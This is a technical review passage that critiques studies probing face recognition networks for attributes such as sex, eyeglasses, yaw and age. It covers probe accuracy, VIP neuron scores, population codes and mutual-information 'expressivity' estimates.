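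Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with and without rebalancing, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. For Blurry, their error rates imply that rebalancing lowered plain accuracy from 96.6% to 89.3%, while it raised balanced accuracy from 76% to 91%. Averaged over all 40 attributes, rebalancing lowered plain accuracy by about 4.4 points. Diniz and Schwartz don't mention rebalancing the multitask network, and its scores for necklaces and narrow eyes are close to the majority guess, as you would expect without it. As a rough estimate, differences in training could therefore account for more than half of the 7.1-point gap between the best layers and the multitask network. Zhang and colleagues' network had never learned identities, and they tested it only on frontal faces.

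Each weak-looking result then needs its own check. If 5.1% of the test images are blurry, an accuracy of 83.4% means that the probe mislabeled between 12% and 17% of the sharp images as blurry, depending on how many of the blurry ones it identified. Zhang and colleagues' rebalanced network mislabeled 11% of the sharp images, so the best layer may be fairly good at predicting blur. For Wearing Necklace, the same calculation shows that the probe mislabeled at least 29% of the images without a necklace, compared with 23% for the rebalanced network. The Oval Face result is poor by any calculation, but the rebalanced network also misclassified 29% of the oval faces and 32% of the others.

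Plain accuracy had already misled people about some of these attributes. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) found that always guessing the more common label beat the previous state of the art on Narrow Eyes and Double Chin. Balanced accuracy can mislead too. In *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, Lingenfelter and Hand trained a network that reached 88.4% balanced accuracy, although on average only 58.6% of its positive predictions were correct. They recommend measures that ignore correct negatives, which are useful for tasks such as searching photographs for necklaces. Balanced accuracy is still a reasonable measure of whether a layer carries information about an attribute, and the accuracy curves don't have the test set's problem because both of their samples are balanced.

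The thesis also ranks the attributes by how close the best layer comes to the multitask network. Diniz concludes that face recognition networks favour things people can easily change, such as hats and glasses, over permanent features such as the shape of the nose. The ranking doesn't support this very well, because Wearing Necklace comes last and High Cheekbones comes seventh. The ranking also follows how balanced the labels are, with the eight most balanced attributes all among the first 14. Differently trained classifiers would produce this pattern even if the network represented every attribute equally well.

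The labels may also explain why the permanent features did badly. Lingenfelter and Hand found that almost all CelebA labels vary between photographs of the same person, and that several attributes are too subjective or too poorly labelled to predict reliably. Diniz compared the probes with the multitask network partly to allow for noisy labels. This is sensible, but both classifiers would need training data with the same balance.

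### The sawtooth

The accuracy curves of the five declining attributes zigzag as they fall. This zigzag, which Diniz and Schwartz call a sawtooth pattern, follows the design of the network and also appears, more faintly, in the curves of the other attributes.

ResNet50 consists mainly of 16 *residual blocks* of three convolutional layers each. A typical block near the start receives 256 feature maps. Its first layer combines these into 64 maps, its second applies 3 by 3 filters to the 64, and its third expands them to 256 again. Meanwhile a *skip connection* carries the block's input x around all three layers and adds it to their result F(x):

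output = x + F(x).

The sawtooth peaks at the block outputs, after this addition, and dips at the two narrow layers. Alain and Bengio got much smoother results for a ResNet-50, but they used one probe per block, so they couldn't have seen these dips.

In a simple chain of layers, information lost at one layer could never return in a later one. Here the accuracy recovers at the end of the block because x, which contained the attribute all along, bypassed the narrow layers. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that the network discards some information about the attribute at the dips, possibly because it isn't relevant for recognition. But the dips are evidence of what is easy to read from the narrow layers, and show very little about what the network as a whole has kept. Judging that requires comparing the output of one block with the output of the next. The overall decline of the five attributes is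 better evidence of a loss than the dips.

In his thesis, Diniz adds that F(x) may subtract the irrelevant information from x. This is possible, but it fits badly with the dips. Suppose that one value in x is 2 for smiling faces and 0 for others, and that the block reduces the 2 to 1. F(x) then has to be −1 for smiling faces and 0 for the rest, so the narrow layers must carry information about who is smiling. A probe should have some success in those layers, unless the information is in a form that PLS and QDA can't use. A deep dip is more consistent with a branch that mostly ignores the attribute. Such a branch could still make the attribute harder to read from the block's output by adding unrelated variation.

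The narrow layers also give the probe fewer values. In the first group of blocks, each map is 56 by 56, so a narrow layer has 200,704 values and a block output has 802,816. This difference alone could make accuracy dip. One could test this by training the probe on 64 of the 256 output maps, picked at random. If accuracy stayed well above that of the narrow layers, the number of maps wouldn't explain the dip. Diniz and Schwartz report probes on the eight best filters of each layer, but those results don't rule out this explanation, because choosing the best eight from 256 is an advantage over choosing them from 64.

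MobileNetV2 is another test of whether a shortage of dimensions causes the dips, because its blocks have the opposite shape to ResNet50's. Most of them expand the maps in the middle and narrow them at the end, where the skip connection joins. Diniz found the sawtooth in this network too and says the dips fall inside the blocks, but he shows the exact alignment only for ResNet50. If they do fall there in MobileNetV2, a shortage of dimensions can't be the cause, since the layers inside the blocks are the wide ones. A shortage also doesn't readily explain why the dips are much sharper for attributes that change from photograph to photograph. Identity training does explain this, if it leads the inner layers to process what distinguishes people while the skip connection carries everything else past them.

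## Using classifier weights to find the neurons that carry an attribute

An accuracy curve doesn't show which of a layer's neurons the probe depends on. Diniz and Schwartz shortlisted neurons using the weights from PLS, which they had already used to compress each layer for the accuracy curves. They then tested only the shortlisted neurons, because training a separate classifier on every neuron would take far too long. They concluded that attributes are "highly concentrated on a few neurons, instead of being entangled in the entire layer". The shortlist works fairly well, but the evidence that attributes are this concentrated is much weaker.

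### The VIP score

PLS turned each layer into eight weighted sums, or components, so every neuron has eight weights. *Variable importance in projection* (VIP) combines them into one score. For neuron j in a layer of m neurons, the standard formula is

VIP(j) = √( m × Σᵢ SSᵢ (wᵢⱼ/‖wᵢ‖)² / Σᵢ SSᵢ ).

Here wᵢⱼ is the neuron's weight in component i, ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of that component's weight vector, and SSᵢ is the amount of variation in the label that the component explains. A neuron gets a high score if it has large weights in the components that predict the attribute best.

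Within one component, the terms (wᵢⱼ/‖wᵢ‖)² add up to 1 over all the neurons. The squared scores of the whole layer therefore add up to m × ΣSSᵢ/ΣSSᵢ = m, so they average 1.

In the earlier PLS example, with four images and three neurons, the first component's weights were 1, 1 and 0, and the second's were −1, 1 and −1. SSᵢ is calculated by multiplying each image's label by its score on component i, adding up the results, squaring the total and dividing it by the sum of the squared scores. It is 8²/32 = 2 for the first component and 6²/18 = 2 for the second, so the two components count equally.

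| Neuron (invented data) | Share of first component | Share of second component | Squared VIP | VIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3 × (1/4 + 1/6) = 1.25 | 1.12 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3 × (1/4 + 1/6) = 1.25 | 1.12 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 3 × (0 + 1/6) = 0.50 | 0.71 |

The squared scores average 1, as they should. A and B have the same score, although only B can separate all four images by itself. C scores 0.71, even though a classifier using only C would do no better than chance.

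Diniz and Schwartz print the formula with wᵢⱼ where the standard version has wᵢⱼ², and Diniz repeats this in his thesis. It's almost certainly a misprint. Weights can be negative, and for neuron C the printed formula would mean taking the square root of −0.87. It also doesn't fit the scores in Diniz's histograms, which only go up to about 6. In a layer of 200,704 neurons with equal positive weights, it would give every neuron a score of about 21.

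For a filter, Diniz and Schwartz averaged the VIP scores of all the neurons in its feature map.

### How rare high scores are

Very few neurons have high scores. Diniz plotted the scores for three randomly selected combinations of attribute and layer, and found that the number of neurons fell exponentially as the score rose above 1. Diniz and Schwartz take a similar plot for Male as a sign that a few neurons hold most of the information.

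However, part of this rarity comes from the formula. Since the squared scores average 1, at most one neuron in nine can score 3 or higher, and at most one in 25 can score 5 or higher. This holds for any network and attribute, so the rarity of high scores is weak evidence for concentration.

A more informative test is whether a neuron's VIP score predicts how useful the neuron is alone. Diniz picked 50 neurons from each layer, spread evenly over the range of scores, and trained a classifier on each one. The correlation between VIP and accuracy averaged 0.93 across all layers and attributes. When he replaced VIP with the neuron's average activation on faces that have the attribute, the correlation was only 0.38.

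This comparison favours VIP somewhat, because spreading the sample over the VIP range includes far more high-scoring neurons than a random sample would, and a wider range usually raises a correlation. But the difference is still large, and VIP seems a reasonable way to choose which neurons to test.

### The eight best neurons and filters

For each attribute and layer, Diniz and Schwartz trained a QDA classifier on the eight neurons with the highest VIP scores. This classifier was about as accurate as the probe on the entire layer in the middle layers, but much less accurate for most attributes in the first and last layers.

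They think the gap in the first layers arises because each neuron covers only a small part of the photograph. CelebA faces are aligned, so a given neuron usually covers the same part of the face, but features still shift with hairstyle and expression. A neuron that covers only a few pixels can easily miss a feature that has shifted.

To test this, they took all positions of the eight best filters instead and used PLS to compress them to eight values. The gap in the first layers shrank, which supports their explanation. But this doesn't show that a small part of the layer holds the attribute. One filter in the first layer of a ResNet50 has 12,544 neurons, and its feature map is essentially a filtered copy of the photograph, in which the glasses are probably still visible.

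Diniz and Schwartz suggest that neurons in the last layers start to specialise in identity, so that information about an attribute is spread over many of them. If so, their conclusion about concentration doesn't apply to the layers closest to the embedding. The gap may also arise because VIP scores each neuron separately, and the eight highest-scoring neurons may all respond to much the same thing. Eight neurons that complemented each other might have done better.

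### The best single neuron

Diniz and Schwartz also looked for the best single neuron for each attribute. The candidates were the eight highest-scoring neurons in every layer, roughly 400 per network. They chose and tested the best neuron the same way as the best layer, and repeated the search for filters.

| Attribute | Best neuron | Best filter | Best layer | Multitask network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
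| Male | 96.2% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Wearing Hat | 96.3% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Smiling | 83.4% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Gray Hair | 79.5% | 88.8% | 92.5% | 98.0% |
| Straight Hair | 53.3% | 59.6% | 70.6% | 81.9% |
| Narrow Eyes | 75.2% | 72.4% | 71.3% | 85.6% |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4% | 79.5% | 83.1% | 90.2% |

For the Male attribute, a classifier that uses one number per photograph is right 96.2% of the time, compared with about 58% for always guessing the more common answer. The same guessing strategy is right 93.5% of the time for eyeglasses and 95.1% for hats, so the classifier results for those attributes are less impressive than they look.

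On average, the best neuron is 5.7 points less accurate than the best layer, and the best filter is 3.6 points less accurate. The gap varies widely by attribute. For a single neuron, it is 1.5 points for Male but 17.3 for Straight Hair. For Narrow Eyes, the neuron is more accurate than the layer, probably because the test set is unbalanced.

The results also depend on the architecture. In Diniz's thesis, the best neuron for Male reaches 97.3% in MobileNetV2 but only 89.9% in VGG16, even though the best VGG16 layer reaches 97.9%. For Gray Hair, VGG16 has by far the best neuron, at 93.7%. So training a network to recognise people doesn't reliably produce a good single neuron for sex or for gray hair.

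Diniz and Schwartz claim that their single-neuron accuracies for sex, eyeglasses and hats are less than three points below those of deep networks trained on attributes. For sex and hats, this is true against both LNets+ANets, which Liu and colleagues trained on attribute labels, and the multitask network that Diniz and Schwartz trained themselves. For eyeglasses, it is true only against LNets+ANets, which scored 99.0%, 2.9 points above the neuron. The multitask network scored 99.5%, 3.4 points above the neuron.

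When both accuracies are near 100%, a gap of three points can also mean a large relative difference in errors. The eyeglasses neuron gets 3.9% of the test faces wrong, compared with 0.5% for the multitask network, so the neuron makes nearly eight times as many mistakes.

### Neurons that respond less to glasses

A neuron can be useful for detecting glasses without responding strongly to them. Diniz and Schwartz showed this by taking the eight neurons with the highest VIP scores for Eyeglasses in the 34th layer and running all the CelebA test images through the network. For each neuron, they made one average face from the 100 images that produced the highest activation and another from the 100 that produced the lowest. The glasses didn't always appear in the high-activation average, because some of the neurons respond less when a person wears glasses.

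This is a problem for *activation maximisation*, a common way of visualising what a neuron does, in which an image is adjusted until the neuron's activation is as high as possible and a person then interprets the result. For a neuron whose activation drops when it sees glasses, the image might show bare skin around the eyes, and a viewer would probably not guess that the neuron is good at detecting glasses. Ranking neurons by their average activation on faces with glasses has the same flaw, which may be why it predicted single-neuron accuracy so poorly.

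The classifiers don't have this problem. QDA can assign low activations to glasses as easily as high ones. VIP also ignores the sign of a weight, because it squares it. (The printed formula wouldn't, and would tend to push neurons with negative weights off the shortlist. Finding them on it is further evidence of a misprint.)

Diniz and Schwartz call their average faces very simplistic, and these have the same weaknesses as the ones that Liu and colleagues made.

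### Why large weights can be misleading

More generally, a linear classifier can give a large weight to a measurement that carries no signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), a paper on analyzing brain scans, gives an example with two measurements. One contains a signal plus noise, and the other contains only the same noise. The best linear classifier subtracts the second from the first to leave the pure signal, so it gives the two measurements weights of equal size.

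In another of their examples, the classifier gives the measurement without a signal twice the weight of the one with it, because it needs that large weight to cancel noise. The measurement without a signal has a correlation of only 0.04 with the label, but using it raises the classifier's correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

The same thing can happen in a face network. Suppose neuron 1 responds to both glasses and the brightness of the photograph, while neuron 2 responds only to brightness. A probe may put a large weight on neuron 2 to correct for the effect of brightness on neuron 1. Someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that neuron 2 detects glasses.

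Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an *activation pattern*, which shows how strongly the classifier's output appears in each measurement. With a single output, the pattern is proportional to each measurement's covariance with that output. For an ordinary least-squares classifier, it is also proportional to the covariance with the label, which you can calculate for each measurement separately without training a classifier.

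They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 measurements each, where they knew which measurements contained the signal. The activation patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the classifier weights. A classifier forced to use few measurements still put large weights on a region without any signal. A probe that uses only a few neurons is therefore not evidence that only those neurons carry the attribute.

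### Which PLS quantities have this problem

PLS produces several quantities that could be used to rank neurons, but only some of them are safe to use. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of photograph: bright with glasses, dark with glasses, bright without glasses and dark without glasses. Glasses add 1 to neuron 1 and their absence subtracts 1, while brightness adds 2 to both neurons and darkness subtracts 2. For the four kinds of photograph, in that order, neuron 1 has the values 3, −1, 1 and −3, and neuron 2 has the values 2, −2, 2 and −2.

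| Quantity (invented data) | Neuron 1: glasses and brightness | Neuron 2: brightness only |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in first component | 1 | 0 |
| Coefficient on first score | 1 | 0.8 |
| Weight in second component | 0 | −1 |
| Weight in final prediction | 1 | −1 |
| VIP | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Best accuracy of the neuron alone | 75% | 50% |

The first weight vector passes the test. Its entries are proportional to the neurons' covariances with the label, which form the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues derive for least squares. Neuron 2 has the same average activation with and without glasses, so its weight is zero.

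The coefficients that PLS uses for deflation fail this test. They measure how much each neuron rises with the first score, which here is just neuron 1, including its response to brightness. Haufe and colleagues also warn that a pattern is only as good as the signal the classifier has extracted.

The second component uses neuron 2 to remove the brightness, which makes the prediction perfect but gives neuron 2 a large weight. Because this component explains 80% of the variation in the label, it also dominates the VIP scores. Neuron 2 therefore gets twice the score of neuron 1, even though it carries no information about glasses. In this two-neuron setup, the neuron without the glasses signal gets the higher score whenever brightness varies more than that signal does.

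VIP therefore does not reliably measure what a neuron carries. Its high correlation with single-neuron accuracy suggests that cases this bad are uncommon in the ResNet50, but using only the first component would be safer.

The accuracies that Diniz and Schwartz report for single neurons don't depend on how they chose the neurons. If neuron 2 were shortlisted, readers could tell from its 50% accuracy that it was a poor choice. At worst, it would take the place of a better neuron, so the reported accuracies may be lower than the best ones possible.

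When two attributes tend to occur together, even the first weight vector and the single-neuron tests cannot show which one a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that detects lipstick or beards could predict sex well. The neuron with 96.2% accuracy for Male may respond to a feature like these.

### One neuron is enough, but are there only a few?

That accuracy shows that one neuron is enough to predict sex well, but thousands of others could carry the same information. This is quite likely in a convolutional layer, where neurons at neighbouring positions in a feature map receive input from overlapping parts of the face. In a layer of 200,704 neurons, even the top 1% is about 2,000 neurons.

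To show that only a few neurons carry an attribute, one would have to remove them, train a new probe on the rest, and find that it fails. Diniz and Schwartz didn't report this test. Diniz did find that setting the highest-scoring tenth of a layer's neurons to zero lowered the accuracy of whole-layer probes on later layers by at most four points. He concluded that later layers depend more on many low-scoring neurons together than on a few high-scoring ones, which counts against the claim that only a few neurons carry an attribute.

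The best evidence on how an embedding stores attributes comes from *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020), later published in a journal as *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021). They studied the 512 neurons of the embedding in a 101-layer ResNet trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people, using about 22,000 test images of 3,531 other people. To classify sex, they used linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier, and tested it on people it hadn't seen in training.

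With all 512 neurons, the classifier was 91.1% accurate, but individual neurons carried little information about sex. On average, sex explained 0.45% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and 4.1% for the best neuron. If activations follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, a classifier that used only the best neuron would be right about 58% of the time on a balanced test set. For a single neuron to reach 96.2%, sex would have to explain about 76% of the variation in its activation.

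These weak neurons can still predict accurately together because each one carries slightly different information. Parde and colleagues found that the neurons were nearly uncorrelated, with 95% of pairwise correlations below 0.17. If the neurons were independent, 512 of average strength would be about 94% accurate together, not far above the measured 91.1%.

Parde and colleagues also report that 71.5% of the neurons differed significantly between men and women. This percentage is probably too high, because the test treats all images as independent although many show the same person. But the main result doesn't depend on it. No single neuron in the embedding predicts sex well, and the classifier's accuracy fell steadily as they gave it smaller random sets of neurons.

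Identity and pose behaved differently:

| What they predicted | All 512 neurons | Small random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Almost perfect | 0.95 with 16 neurons, 0.72 with 2 |
| Sex | 91.1% correct | Gradual decline |
| Yaw | Within 7.35 degrees | No better than chance with 32 neurons |

The identity score is the probability that the network represents two images of one person as more similar than two images of different people, so 0.5 is chance. On average, identity explained 69% of the variation in a neuron, which is why so few neurons were enough to recognise people. Accurate predictions of yaw needed nearly half of the embedding. Even within one layer, then, information about some attributes is spread across more neurons than information about others.

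Parde and colleagues argue for looking for attributes in directions, or weighted sums of all the neurons, instead of in single neurons. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Identity was strongest in the first components. Information about sex peaked in components 2 to 10 and again around 164 to 202, and information about yaw peaked around 220 to 230. Each neuron carried a mixture of all three.

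Such mixtures are likely in an embedding. A system compares embeddings by distance or angle, and neither changes if you rotate all the embeddings in the same way, although the rotation changes what each neuron contains. An embedding with a dedicated neuron for sex would therefore be no better for comparing faces than a rotated version in which every neuron held a little of the information, and there are far more possible embeddings of the second kind.

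This is compatible with the high single-neuron accuracies of Diniz and Schwartz, who could choose neurons from any layer. In their networks, eight neurons from the last layers were also too few for high accuracy, consistent with Parde and colleagues' results. Earlier layers may have better single neurons because the network usually applies a threshold to each neuron's output before passing it on, so it matters which information each neuron holds. Position could also help. A neuron whose input always comes from the bridge of the nose is useful for detecting glasses, but the final pooling averages over positions.

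Searching an embedding for a "sex neuron" could therefore find nothing, even though a linear probe predicts sex from the embedding with 91% accuracy. This matters for privacy because deleting the few neurons most correlated with sex would probably leave most of the information in place.

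## Dhar and colleagues, 2019, on mutual information instead of accuracy

Parde and colleagues scored their predictions of sex in percent correct and of yaw in degrees of error. Percentages and degrees can't be compared directly, so we can't tell from these results which attribute an embedding represents better. The experiments on CelebA avoided this problem by using only yes-or-no attributes, which leaves out head angle and age in years. Dhar and colleagues wanted one scale for all attributes, so they replaced probe accuracy with *expressivity*, a neural network's estimate of the mutual information between a layer's features and an attribute.

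### A common scale for sex and head angle

In terms of uncertainty, the mutual information between a layer's features F and an attribute A is

I(F; A) = H(A) − H(A | F).

H(A) is the entropy of the attribute, which measures how hard it is to guess, and H(A | F) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the features. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

If half the faces are men, sex has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a layer from which sex can be predicted perfectly carries 0.69 nats about it. If the best prediction is right only 90% of the time, the layer carries 0.37. For a continuous attribute such as yaw, the information grows as the errors shrink. If the errors follow a bell curve, halving their typical size adds 0.69 nats, whether you measure yaw in degrees or radians.

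An equivalent definition of mutual information is easier to estimate. It compares the real data, in which each face comes with its own attribute value, with data in which faces and values are paired at random. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the features and the attribute are unrelated, because shuffling the values then does not change the distribution.

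### Training on matched and shuffled pairs

To calculate this divergence directly, you would need the probability of every combination of features and attribute, which is hopeless for vectors with hundreds of values. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced a method called MINE that trains a small network to estimate it, and Dhar and colleagues adopted this method. The small network, T, takes a feature vector and an attribute value together and outputs one number. Training adjusts T to maximise

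V = average of T(f, a) over matched pairs − ln(average of e^T(f, ã) over shuffled pairs).

A matched pair combines a face's features f with its own attribute value a. Shuffling the attribute values among the faces in a batch gives random pairs (f, ã). V rises when T gives high outputs for matched pairs and low outputs for random ones, which is possible only if the features and the attribute are related. Donsker and Varadhan proved that V, calculated with the true averages, never exceeds the mutual information and equals it for the best possible T.

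Suppose half the faces are men, and a layer has a single on-off value that agrees with the person's sex for 90% of faces. The value and the sex then agree in 90% of matched pairs and 50% of shuffled pairs. If T outputs zero when they disagree, V depends only on what T outputs when they agree.

| Output for agreement (invented data) | Average over matched pairs | Logarithm term | V |
|---|---|---|---|
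| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 2.2 | 1.98 | 1.61 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.33 | 0.27 |

The best output gives 0.37 nats, the correct answer, while a smaller or larger output gives less.

Dhar and colleagues used a T with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. For each attribute at each layer of the face recognition network, they trained T 16 times, each time from new random weights. They averaged the 16 results, so the repeats only made the estimate less noisy. They describe the repeats as a wider search for the best T, but that would require keeping the highest result instead.

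### The networks, images and labels

Dhar and colleagues studied two networks trained to recognize identity: a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet-v2, which combines skip connections with parallel filters of several sizes. They examined four layers of the ResNet and five of the Inception-ResNet, the last in each being an embedding of 512 values. They also tested the raw image, converted to greyscale. Zhong and colleagues had already compared layers, but Dhar's group also tracked attributes during training and claimed to be the first to do so.

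The test images came from IJB-C, which contains 31,334 photographs and 117,542 video frames of 3,531 people. The attribute values came from another network, All-in-One, which estimated each face's yaw in degrees, its age in years and the probability that it was male. Expressivity therefore measures how much information a layer contains about All-in-One's estimates, including any mistakes caused by a face's appearance.

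Dhar and colleagues kept a random selection of the feature maps from each convolutional layer. The share they kept ranged from 1% in one ResNet layer to 46% in a late layer of the Inception-ResNet, so differences between these layers are hard to interpret.

### Age, sex and yaw in the embedding

In the raw image and the earlier layers, yaw, sex and age had high expressivity and identity had the lowest. Dhar and colleagues measured identity like the other attributes by giving each person a number and treating it as an attribute value. In the embedding, identity and age had very high expressivity, while yaw and sex were at their lowest. In both networks, the embedding's expressivity was higher for age than for sex, and higher for sex than for yaw. In the ResNet's embedding, it was 1.19 for age and 0.59 for yaw.

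Dhar and colleagues took this order as a sign of how important each attribute is for recognition, which is a separate question from how well the embedding represents it. They also gave three reasons why age may score too high:

- Most of the IJB-C images come from a short period, so a person's age hardly varies and anything that identifies the person also reveals the age.
- The age labels are estimates based on appearance, and are probably less accurate than the labels for yaw and sex.
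- Age has a higher entropy than the other attributes.

The entropy problem is the most serious, because features can't provide more information about an attribute than its entropy. For a label with two values, the limit is 0.69 nats. Even if the embedding revealed everyone's sex with certainty, sex would still rank below age, at 1.19. The limit is only approximate here because the sex labels are probabilities, but a good classifier outputs values close to 0 or 1 for most faces.

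The ranking could even be misleading about which attribute is easiest to predict. Sex ranks above yaw, so its score must exceed 0.59. With a two-valued label and equal numbers of men and women, a classifier would have to be about 98% accurate to reach that score. If the estimate is right, sex can be predicted almost perfectly from the embedding, although it ranks second.

Pal, Huang and Chellappa (2025), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender*, applied expressivity to networks that recognise people by their bodies. They concede that entropy and the distribution of labels can affect comparisons between attributes, and call this an inherent limitation of measures based on mutual information. This limitation weakens the main argument for replacing accuracy, since two attributes can be measured in the same unit and still have very different maximum scores. The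 share of an attribute's variation that a probe explains would be easier to compare, because it runs from 0 to 1 for both sex and yaw.

### Why identity expressivity can rise with depth

Identity expressivity rose sharply between the final pooling layer and the embedding, even though, by the data processing inequality, the true mutual information between features and identity can't increase from one layer to the next.

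Some increases between convolutional layers could come from the random selection of maps, or from skip connections that carry information around a layer. Neither explains the increase between the pooling layer and the embedding, because Dhar and colleagues used all the values of both.

Dhar and colleagues reply that expressivity reflects how predictable an attribute is from a representation, and should not be read as the representation's information content. They take this distinction from Alain and Bengio.

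Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, later made the idea precise. They define usable information as how much an input improves the best prediction available from a chosen set of predictors. An encrypted message carries as much information as its decrypted text, but someone who can't break the code can use only the decrypted text. Computation can therefore create usable information. With no limit on the predictors, usable information equals mutual information. With linear predictors of a continuous attribute, it equals the share of variation explained, multiplied by the attribute's variance.

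The reply is reasonable, but it means that expressivity is a nonlinear probe with an unusual score, so the result depends on what a network with 256 and 128 hidden units can learn. According to *CCMI* (2019), such estimates are very sensitive to the number of hidden units and layers, the batch size and the learning rate. The reply also contradicts *AttriBE*, which later recommended expressivity over probes on the grounds that probe accuracy measures only predictability. Dhar and colleagues say expressivity measures the same thing.

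The jump in identity may show that identity is easier to learn from the embedding, even if a well-trained T could predict it equally well from both layers. The fully connected layer that produces the embedding computes weighted sums of the pooling layer's values, and the first layer of T also computes weighted sums of its inputs. Unless the network also transforms the embedding's sums nonlinearly, a T attached to the pooling layer could include the embedding's weights in its own and do just as well as one attached to the embedding. If it does worse, training has failed to find those weights.

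The identity labels make this learning harder than necessary. T receives each label as a single number, but the numbers are arbitrary, so person 1,734 may look nothing like person 1,735. T therefore has to learn a rule that changes abruptly from one number to the next.

### Estimates above the possible maximum

V can exceed the mutual information when V is calculated from a limited sample. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) guarantees only that MINE is a lower bound in the limit of large samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018) explain why in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. The logarithm term averages exponentials, so a few very rare pairs with high outputs can dominate it. A sample that misses those pairs makes the term too small and V too large.

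McAllester and Stratos also show that an estimate based on this formula can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of samples, if it is to be a reliable lower bound for any data. They found an error in the theorem Belghazi and colleagues used to work out how many samples MINE needs. The variance of these estimates also grows exponentially with the mutual information, according to *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021).

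This limit is a minor concern for scores near 1, because IJB-C has almost 149,000 images and ln 149,000 is about 11.9. Belghazi and colleagues also tested MINE on Gaussian data with known mutual information, and its estimates came close to the true values. The limit is a greater concern for identity, because its mutual information can be much higher.

*AttriBE* reports identity expressivities of 4 to 6 for videos of 251 people. The entropy of 251 identities is at most ln 251, or about 5.5 nats, so the top of this range is impossible. The estimator used batches of 100. If everyone appears equally often, about two thirds of these batches contain no shuffled pair that matches a body with the right person by chance. In those batches, V can grow without limit as T raises its output for true matches.

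Memorisation can also make an estimate too high. A probe is scored on new faces, but Dhar and colleagues took expressivity from the final value of V in training, and they don't describe holding out any images. A longer vector makes it easier to memorise individual images, and the ResNet's pooling layer has four times as many values as its embedding. This may partly explain why sex and yaw scored lowest in the embedding. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a classifier predicted sex best from the top layer.

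The scores in *AttriBE* suggest that memorisation can raise them. On the videos of 251 people, the highest scores for attributes other than identity were 2 to 2.5, about twice the highest score in a much larger collection. Body mass index (BMI) and head angle varied less in these videos, which should have lowered their entropy and therefore their maximum possible scores. But the visible-light images came from only 31 videos, and frames from the same video look alike, so T could have scored well by memorising them.

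### The comparison with linear regression

Dhar and colleagues checked expressivity against a simpler method by training linear regressions to predict yaw from the ResNet's layers. They used 3,000 randomly chosen images for training and 2,000 for testing.

| Layer | Values per face | Yaw error | Yaw expressivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier convolutional layer | 2,156 | 11.42 | 1.36 |
| Later convolutional layer | 2,057 | 8.64 | 1.48 |
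| Pooling layer | 2,048 | 11.57 | 1.23 |
| Embedding | 512 | 11.65 | 0.59 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the two measures correlate, and the layers do rank in the same order, with lower error corresponding to higher expressivity. However, the sizes of the differences don't match. Expressivity falls by 0.64 nats between the pooling layer and the embedding. If the errors were normally distributed, that would mean typical errors about 1.9 times as large, but the measured error rises by less than 1%.

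Both measures may be wrong about the pooling layer, in opposite directions. A regression with 2,048 weights and only 3,000 training images overfits, which makes its error on new images too high. For ordinary least squares with p bell-shaped inputs and n training images, overfitting multiplies the typical error by about

√((n − 1)/(n − p − 1)).

This factor is 1.78 for the pooling layer and 1.10 for the embedding. Dividing by these factors gives errors of about 6.5 and 10.6 degrees, so the embedding would be much worse for predicting yaw. The correction is too large if Dhar and colleagues penalised large weights, though they don't mention doing so. Memorisation could have raised the pooling layer's expressivity, because that score comes from the training images.

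A fairer comparison uses vectors of the same length. They also measured yaw in the ResNet's embedding at three points during training, when it always had 512 values:

| Training iterations | Yaw error | Yaw expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 9.40 | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | 11.27 | 0.68 |
| 200,000 | 11.65 | 0.59 |

The measures agree well here. In both intervals, the error rises by about 0.42 degrees for every 0.1 that expressivity falls. At that rate, the pooling layer's expressivity of 1.23 would correspond to an error of about 9.0 degrees, well below the measured 11.57.

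Yaw is therefore probably harder to predict from the embedding than from the pooling layer, and overfitting in the regression hides this. But 9.0 and 11.65 degrees differ by only about 30%, much less than the near-doubling that expressivity implies. I would trust expressivity for the direction of the change, but I wouldn't trust either measure for its size. Training the regression on 100,000 images would nearly remove the overfitting, and scoring T on new people would show how much T had memorised.

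### How attributes change during training

Dhar and colleagues report that the expressivity of yaw, sex and age in the ResNet's embedding peaked within the first 25,000 iterations. In the Inception-ResNet, this took up to 40,000. The expressivity of yaw then fell rapidly, that of sex and age fell slightly, and that of identity generally continued to rise. They suggest that the networks first learn general concepts of pose, sex and age, and then make their features almost independent of pose.

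The early rise is hard to interpret. Both networks had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, so iteration 0 isn't a baseline for an untrained network. At iteration 0, Dhar and colleagues also had to use vectors of 2,048 and 1,536 values, because the 512-value layer for identity didn't exist yet.

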